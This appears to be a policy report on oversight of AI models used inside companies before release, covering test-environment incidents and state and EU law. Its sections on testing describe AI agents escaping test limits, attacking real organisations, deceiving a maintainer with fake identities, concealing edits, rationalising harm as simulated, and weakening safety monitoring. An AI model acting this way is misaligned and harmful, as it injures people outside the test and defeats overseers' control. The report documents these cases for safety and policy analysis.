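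The gap closed in April 2026. Anthropic's February report had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company later changed the report's rating from very low to low. It says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues" that it doesn't know about.

In April, acting on an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data. However, a few people whom Anthropic had not vetted were already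 using a model that it was withholding from the public that month.

### Insiders with the most access

Anthropic's safety policy recommends a much stricter standard for insiders. Neither a developer's models nor theft of their weights should significantly increase the risk that any user or team of users causes a catastrophe, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. The policy lists this recommendation under its threshold for automated research.

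Anthropic doesn't explain its choice of threshold in detail. A plausible reason is that an employee planning something catastrophic today would probably need help from colleagues, and one of them might refuse or report the plan. Once models can do the work of a whole research staff, that employee may not need anyone's help.

The standard would be hard to meet because red-teamers need a version of the model without safeguards and engineers need access to the weights. A developer could reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve any use of an unprotected model, logging all such use, and giving most staff the same protected version that customers get.

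Anthropic's voluntary policy recommends this standard for the whole industry, but it does not oblige the company to follow it, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. The lack of an obligation matters more since November, when the company disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated research, because the recommendation now applies to its own situation.

Anthropic's own plans at this threshold are more modest. It intends to use AI to search the logs of its development work for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. This would cover human conduct, which is missed by monitors that look only at the model's. In August, thezvi noted that Anthropic's security for model weights was still at the level it adopted in 2025, which treats attacks by states as out of scope and doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders. thezvi thinks good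 enough security would deal with theft and perhaps with misuse by staff, but not with a company that comes to hold too much power.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

The other two companies' frameworks require safeguards or a safety case in more cases before release than for internal use. OpenAI's requirements apply during development only at the Critical threshold, and Google DeepMind's safety case covers internal use only for AI research. Google DeepMind's framework would therefore let many employees use a model that could help with weapons before anyone had made a full argument that this was safe.

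OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra in August. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

None of this is as detailed as Anthropic's account of its reviews, its monitoring and their failures. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that searches for its failures and publishes them will look worse than one that doesn't, so Anthropic's account doesn't show that it has the most gaps. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problems.

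One outside study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, is a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March, including almost three weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Because the study was about misalignment, it does not show how well these companies guard against misuse by their own staff.

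### What the UK's institute wants

By October 2026, the British government's testers at AISI had also turned their attention to the period before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, especially because risks now emerge during development. AISI considers new technical practices and controls for these earlier risks the most urgent need. It wants to work them out with developers and other technical bodies, including its American counterpart, and the results could later inform formal standards.

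AISI is not trying to impose requirements and has no power to do so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to new models before release, let alone before internal use.

There is also a technical reason to begin with shared practice. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) says that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. It warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Reading a model's chain of thought could easily be one of them, given how often Anthropic has accidentally exposed that reasoning to grading. A rule requiring developers to monitor internal use this way might be out of date within a few model generations.

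## Can the testing itself cause harm?

Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests broke into the systems of several real organisations and tried to deceive real people. The testers had turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so these agents were less restricted than the products customers use.

### Why a hacking test is risky

Testers can learn something about a model's hacking ability from written questions, but much more by giving it a computer, software tools and a practice network to attack. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a test without internet access may underestimate how much the model could help them.

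Giving a model tools and internet access during a test makes the result more accurate but also makes a mistake more dangerous. Biology testers can use harmless substitutes, but a hacking test uses the same tools and methods as a real attack, so only the limits on what the model can reach keep the test from becoming a real attack.

Anthropic says hacking tests are unusually likely to go wrong because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. If one run in 20,000 went wrong, a developer that did 100,000 runs would expect five such cases.

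### The AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that agents in a routine cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI stopped the test within about an hour of the alert, up to three days after the behaviour began.

The agents were attempting a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

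| Model | Runs | Runs in which an agent went beyond the test | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 looks much worse than the others, but its runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it left behind.

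In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

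AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The mistake may have encouraged the behaviour but can't fully explain it, because agents also went beyond the test in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In August, AISI could not say whether the agents understood that their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by re-creating the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, although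 the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Honest confusion about whether the targets were real therefore explains at most part of the behaviour.

### What the institute changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. The first was tighter control of internet access. Such access had been standard in its cyber tests, but staff now have to justify granting it, and finer network controls limit what an agent can reach. The second was real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions beyond the task. In July, AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which caught the agents only afterwards.

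Third, AISI changed how it designs tests. It now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and it limits in advance how far the model could get. It also planned extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that all three changes were in place. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, supported the work. AISI could now resume most of its testing, but it called this only the first phase and said more security work remained. In August, it had said it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

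Later in October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is a higher standard than it applied in July. AISI had not previously thought that models with alignment training clearly needed to be told to avoid this kind of behaviour, so it was relying partly on the training to prevent it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

A week before AISI's alert, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. OpenAI calls this a model evaluation incident. It was one of the reasons the company paused training in August.

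OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the company's response. OpenAI built offline environments for training and testing its frontier models, had its strongest models attack the boundaries to find weaknesses, and then resumed frontier training. Training raises the same concern as testing because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

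### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests built by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access without either company knowing.

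| Model | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took login details from one company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was not |
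| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The model that did stop had already broken in. Anthropic thinks the three cases are consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from so few.

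Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12, but AISI counted unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, and all its runs used the same hard challenge with the internet deliberately switched on.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, and disclosed it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents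 and no others as serious.

This is fairly good evidence that serious cases were rare at Anthropic, though it depends on Claude recognising misbehaviour by other versions of itself. It is not evidence about other companies. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google and Meta also had incidents, and that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

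In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it attributed them to both and named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because a misconfiguration explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real.

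### Changes to Anthropic's tests and training

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had relied largely on the set-up of the test environment for protection, and it used the pause to add other layers. When a new classifier detects an attempt to leave a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests to more isolated environments.

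Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. Tests have no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each one. The tester also has to monitor the test in real time and confirm that an agent can complete the task. Instructions must state what is out of bounds as a rule ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description ("You do not have internet access"). A rule still applies if the model turns out to have access, but a false description may lead the model to take everything it sees as part of the exercise.

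The problem also occurred outside hacking tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted forms on real websites, in cases disclosed in October, and that Anthropic afterwards also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk *reinforcement learning* exercises for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so it can learn to cheat if an exercise rewards cheating. Most of the exercises had resumed by 31 August, but some were still waiting for manual review or a newer classifier.

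In April, before it knew of any of these incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete. It fixed the flagged exercises before putting them back into use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, and some faulty exercises stayed in use for longer than they should have.

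Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating to find out how much such faults matter. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that faulty training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents in July, though Anthropic suspects that it contributed.

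### Government guidance

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI models' cyber abilities. It focuses on higher-risk tests, where a model can run code or use tools, login details or networks, or where testers have reduced its safeguards. It does not cover agents in ordinary use.

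Before a test, the organisation should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It should give the agent as few permissions as possible and short-lived login details that staff can quickly cancel. Staff should also rehearse an emergency shutdown to confirm they can isolate the system or stop the test. After an incident, the organisation should fix the weaknesses and use what it learned in later tests.

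The Australian government also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's new rules on wording are consistent with this warning, because Anthropic combines clear instructions with isolation and monitoring. A clear instruction takes little effort to write and may prevent many incidents, but a model that rationalizes exceptions can still disregard it.

In October, American agencies published voluntary guidance that, according to Johnson, cautions against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the model in a test. The same month, the president of METR told Congress that companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors because the tests produce too much data for people to read. A practical compromise is to have an AI monitor stop a suspicious run immediately and a person decide whether it may continue, with fixed technical limits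 that apply regardless of the monitor's output.

### A realistic test or a contained one?

Testers have good reasons to make tests realistic. If a closed test underestimates what a model can do, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. Realism also makes a model less likely to detect that it is being tested.

A test of hacking ability can be realistic without access to the real internet. Testers can build a realistic target and copy many of the tools and much of the information the model needs into the closed environment. They could estimate how much the lack of internet access affects scores by testing a weaker model, one that could do little damage, with and without it. The estimate would be rough, because a stronger model might make better use of the internet.

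Containment seems harder to reconcile with tests of how a model chooses to behave, since a model may act less carefully if it believes nobody is real. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing this result on the grounds that the model knew it was in a simulation, even when its reasoning mentions one. Mythos 5 also reasoned that real people were simulated, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated is poor evidence that they are.

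The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. An inaccurate contained test gives the developer a worse estimate, which it can allow for by adding a margin of safety, but an open test that goes wrong harms people who never agreed to take part and may not notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. AISI's new approach of allowing internet access only as an exception that staff have to justify therefore seems right.

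Stopping tests also has a downside. AISI's pause lasted about two months, and in that time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The institute's highest-risk cyber tests were unavailable when they would have been most useful.

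## Do legal duties apply to internal use?

Some legal duties apply to internal use in a few places. California requires large developers to plan for the catastrophic risks of using their own models and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses.

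A law can require a developer to assess the risk from internal use, report that risk, or monitor what staff and AI agents do with a model. It can also let officials stop the developer from using a dangerous model. The three American state laws require assessment and reporting but leave monitoring largely to the developer, and none of them gives officials the power to stop a dangerous model's use.

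### Which models and harms California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

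The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting "with no meaningful human oversight" to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk under the law before anyone outside the company has access to it.

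The condition about oversight excludes much misuse. If a criminal plans a cyberattack and directs the model at each stage, the law may not cover the attack, however much damage it does. A court could decide that a few instructions from a criminal are not meaningful oversight. Developers' own tests measure how much a model helps a human attacker, but on a plain reading the law covers such help for weapons and not for hacking.

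### What a developer must publish

Large developers have to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. One topic is how the developer reviews its assessments and protections before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Another is how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

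The law lets each developer decide what its framework contains, so one company could promise a month of tests before its staff use a new model, while another could promise an afternoon. Once a company has made a promise, breaking it violates the law, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

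Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so failing to follow the voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law. Such a failure might be illegal if the company had misled people, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it.

Developers also have to publish a *transparency report* when they deploy a new frontier model, meaning when they make it available to a third party. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. This is the closest the law comes to requiring published test results, but it would not apply to Anthropic's "Model 2", which is used only internally.

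Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment either. This exception lets outside testers examine a model before its developer has published anything. It probably also covers contractors who rate a model's answers, so a company could give tens of thousands of people access without legally deploying the model. By contrast, the access to Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave selected partners in April 2026 would count as deployment, because they used the model for their own security work.

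### The confidential summaries

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and only has to report to the office in writing.

The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, with identifying details removed, but it does not have to publish anything about the internal-use summaries.

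The word "any" weakens the duty further, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and its own framework determines how often it makes them. A company that assessed internal use once a year might have nothing new to send in most quarters.

Even a diligent company could use a model for weeks before the state heard about it. Staff at Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If summaries are due every 13 weeks and a model's internal use begins at a random time between them, the chance that no summary falls due in the first six weeks is 7/13, or about 54%. The state would then learn about the model from the public announcement, unless the developer chose to report early.

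### What counts as an incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use.

The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a theft would not have to report it under this law until somebody was hurt. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, to which the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply.

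Most of the events that alarmed researchers in 2026 would probably not count as incidents under the law. OpenAI and Anthropic reported no injuries from the break-ins their models carried out during tests. Anthropic's eleven months without biology classifiers on its contractors' platforms would not count either, because a missing safeguard is not an incident unless it leads to one.

The fourth category does not require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened its safety monitoring come closest to meeting this definition. Whether they do depends on if the agents used deception and how much the risk rose, which OpenAI is the first to judge.

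Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed, so SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and requires them to disclose what they find. Gathering evidence is a sensible aim for a first law, but a reporting rule that doesn't cover the events of summer 2026 will not produce much of it.

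The law partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. If employees who work on the risk of critical incidents tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them every month on any investigation.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A company is more likely to comply to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

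### Strong models below the compute threshold

The limit of 10²⁶ operations may exclude some of the models that legislators had in mind. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less computing than this. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), cites a later clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable may have used more.

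Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if even one of its models had crossed the limit. But the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries that SB 53 requires all concern a company's frontier models. The law would therefore not require a company to assess or report the risk from a very capable model below the limit, even if the company used that model throughout its business.

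Better training methods make this more likely every year. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year, and the law would no longer cover it even though it could do the same things.

The California Legislature foresaw this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to models at the frontier. Legislators would have to pass an amendment to make any change. A limit based on test results would track danger better, but a company can calculate how many operations training will take more easily than it can measure a model's ability, and it can do so before training begins.

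### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the act's provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, including the confidential summaries every three months. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years.

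New York learns from registration which companies to ask about, while California has to find this out for itself. But registration does not reveal which models a company uses internally. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law to follow the same template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

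The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the audits and some other duties start a year later.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer had substantially complied. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

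The audit covers the duties on internal use, so an outsider would for the first time have a legal right to check whether a company does what its framework says about its own staff and agents. The audit would not establish that the framework is any good, because a company that had promised very little could still comply fully.

The Senate's text is stricter than California's law in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The state agency apparently must approve any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the default. However, the summaries would start in 2027 and the framework in 2028, so for a year a company would have to summarise its assessments without a legal duty to explain how it makes them.

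### Can European law cover a model that nobody sells?

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The heaviest duties on models apply to those with *systemic risk*. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of California's figure, so many models below California's limit could be above the EU's. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects on the EU market or on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and sets no minimum for deaths or damage.

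Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it agree to assess a model's systemic risk throughout its life, including during development, and to develop or use the model only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. This goes further than the American state laws, which never require a company to stop developing or using a model. However, each signatory decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

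If a company plans to sell a model in the EU, these duties start before the sale. Whether they apply to a model it never sells is less clear. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) examines the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

He finds four possible routes to coverage in the Act's article on scope:

| Wording in the Act | How it could cover internal use | Weakness |
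|---|---|---|
| A provider "putting into service" an AI system | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU | Refers to systems, not models |
| A provider "placing on the market" a system or model | The definition includes free supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, which could mean the developer's own business | Strains the ordinary meaning of the words |
| A "deployer" in the EU | A deployer is anyone using a system under its own authority, which could include a developer's European staff | Applies only to users in the EU |
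| Output "used in the Union" | A system run in California could count if European staff use its results | Applies only if the results reach the EU |

The reference to "own use" is the strongest of these because its plain meaning covers internal deployment. This reference could bring an American company under the Act if the company let staff in its Dublin or Paris office use an unreleased system.

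The main argument against coverage is that the rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, which the Act covers only once a company places them on the market. The Act covers a system, by contrast, once a company puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, a company places its own model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, so nearly every model in serious internal use would be part of a system. Kwon and Casper accept this reasoning. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would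 then cover a company's weaker internal systems but exempt those built on its most capable models.

But the same recital contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company arguing that its internal use is exempt would surely cite this exception first.

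The exception may not help a frontier developer much. Claude's work on Anthropic's production code, for example, would be hard to call inessential to the company's products. A model that only summarised staff meeting minutes would more plausibly qualify. A model that does early research for a product that may never exist falls between these cases, and the recital gives little guidance on it.

A company could also object to Pistillo's use of Recital 97. Under EU law a recital can't override the articles, as he points out when discussing a different one, and the company could argue that Recital 97 stretches "placing on the market" beyond what the article says. He could reply that the recital only clarifies a vague term. His reading is the more plausible one for models that do essential work, but a developer could reasonably disagree until the European Commission or a court settles the matter.

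### The exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to models or systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. If using AI to build better AI counted as scientific research, this exemption would cover the internal use that worries people most.

Pistillo thinks it does not count. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that a model must have no other purpose, but companies usually use their best general model for many kinds of work. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its protection once the resulting system is in service.

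He bases the boundary between them on the EU's rules on chemicals, which make a similar distinction. Those rules treat work as scientific research if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented if it aims to develop a product or scale up its manufacture. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it in isolation, but not a model that helps to train the company's next product.

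The comparison helps in clear cases but fails in others. Pistillo himself notes that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, so size is a poor test. Purpose is also hard to use as a test, because a model might discover a general training method that appears in a scientific journal and also improves every later product.

A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo reads it as ending when internal deployment begins. That point can be hard to identify, because staff may start by trying out a model and gradually come to depend on it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could describe much of such a period as testing.

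### The laws compared

The table sets out how each law treats internal use. The Illinois details come from the text that the state Senate passed.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same template as California | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk |
| Duty to assess | Yes, by the developer's own method | Yes, as in California | Yes, with a framework from 2028 | Yes, if the Act covers internal use |
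| Regular reports | Confidential summaries, every three months by default | Confidential summaries, every three months | Confidential summaries, every three months by default | A high-level framework, but no detailed report until a model reaches the market |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Reporting throughout a model's life under the Code |
| Duty to monitor | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises, with annual audits from 2028 | Assessment throughout a model's life under the Code |
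| Power to stop dangerous use | None | None | None | Some, mainly for models on the market |

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model that has been supplied to others, but a request to reduce a risk could in principle apply to internal use, if the Act covers internal use at all.

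None of these laws explicitly requires a developer to monitor its staff for misuse. The state laws come close by making developers describe how they manage internal risk, but their only example is a model that gets around oversight, which is misalignment rather than misuse. A framework could satisfy that wording even if it provided for monitoring only the model's behaviour and not what employees ask it to do.

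### Why regulators may still see too little

Kwon and Casper, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, find three gaps in these laws. The first is that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, which could depend on the number of users, the length of time, or how far the company relies on the results. Anthropic itself chose when to hold its 24-hour review before opening Mythos Preview to widespread internal use. A company that expanded access one team at a time might never reach an obvious point for review.

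Internal models also change faster than the reporting schedule allows. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and connect it to more internal systems. By March the model could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code requires an updated report when a model's abilities change materially, but here too the company decides what is material.

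Regulators still can't check what companies tell them. Users, journalists and rival companies can examine a released model, but not an internal one. The state laws require summaries, not the test results behind them, and California and New York provide no independent way to verify the summaries. Illinois's audits, which legislators added after Kwon and Casper wrote, should help.

Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies. A law could apply when a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls that use. Such a law would match the danger well but depend on honest reporting. A limit on the total computing a company uses to run an unassessed model would be easier to verify, but could restrict a harmless model with many users and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly. For misuse, reduced safeguards are probably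 the best trigger, because a company knows which versions of its models have them.

### What legislators have proposed

A federal bill from September 2025 shows how easily developers could avoid legal duties for models they use only internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights when the Department of Energy asked. Kwon and Casper point out that the department would first need to know that a model existed. The penalty for refusing would be a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as release outside the developer's custody, so it would not affect a company that never intended to release its model.

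By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. The newsletter Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how directly they would affect internal use:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
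- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A company could still use the model internally while it waited, unless the regulator blocked it.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These measures could reach a model before release, but most of them would take 18 months to start.

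Dario Amodei's outline of November 2026 also focuses on the period before release. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay is aimed at runaway automation of research. Staff could still use the model for other work during the wait, so the delay would do little to stop an employee from misusing it.

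*Guardrails for growth*, from a British parliamentary committee, rightly treats internal deployment and safety evidence before release as separate gaps. A country could require thorough evidence before every release and still have no rule for a model that is used only internally.

### Cost, secrecy and regulatory capture

The direct cost of the state laws is small for the companies they cover. If an annual audit cost $2 million, it would take at most 0.4% of a large developer's revenue. Delay would be a bigger burden, because a company that had to wait 90 days before using each new model could fall that far behind competitors in places without the rule. Kwon and Casper also warn that if the law draws the line between research and use too early, it could burden legitimate experiments, including safety research.

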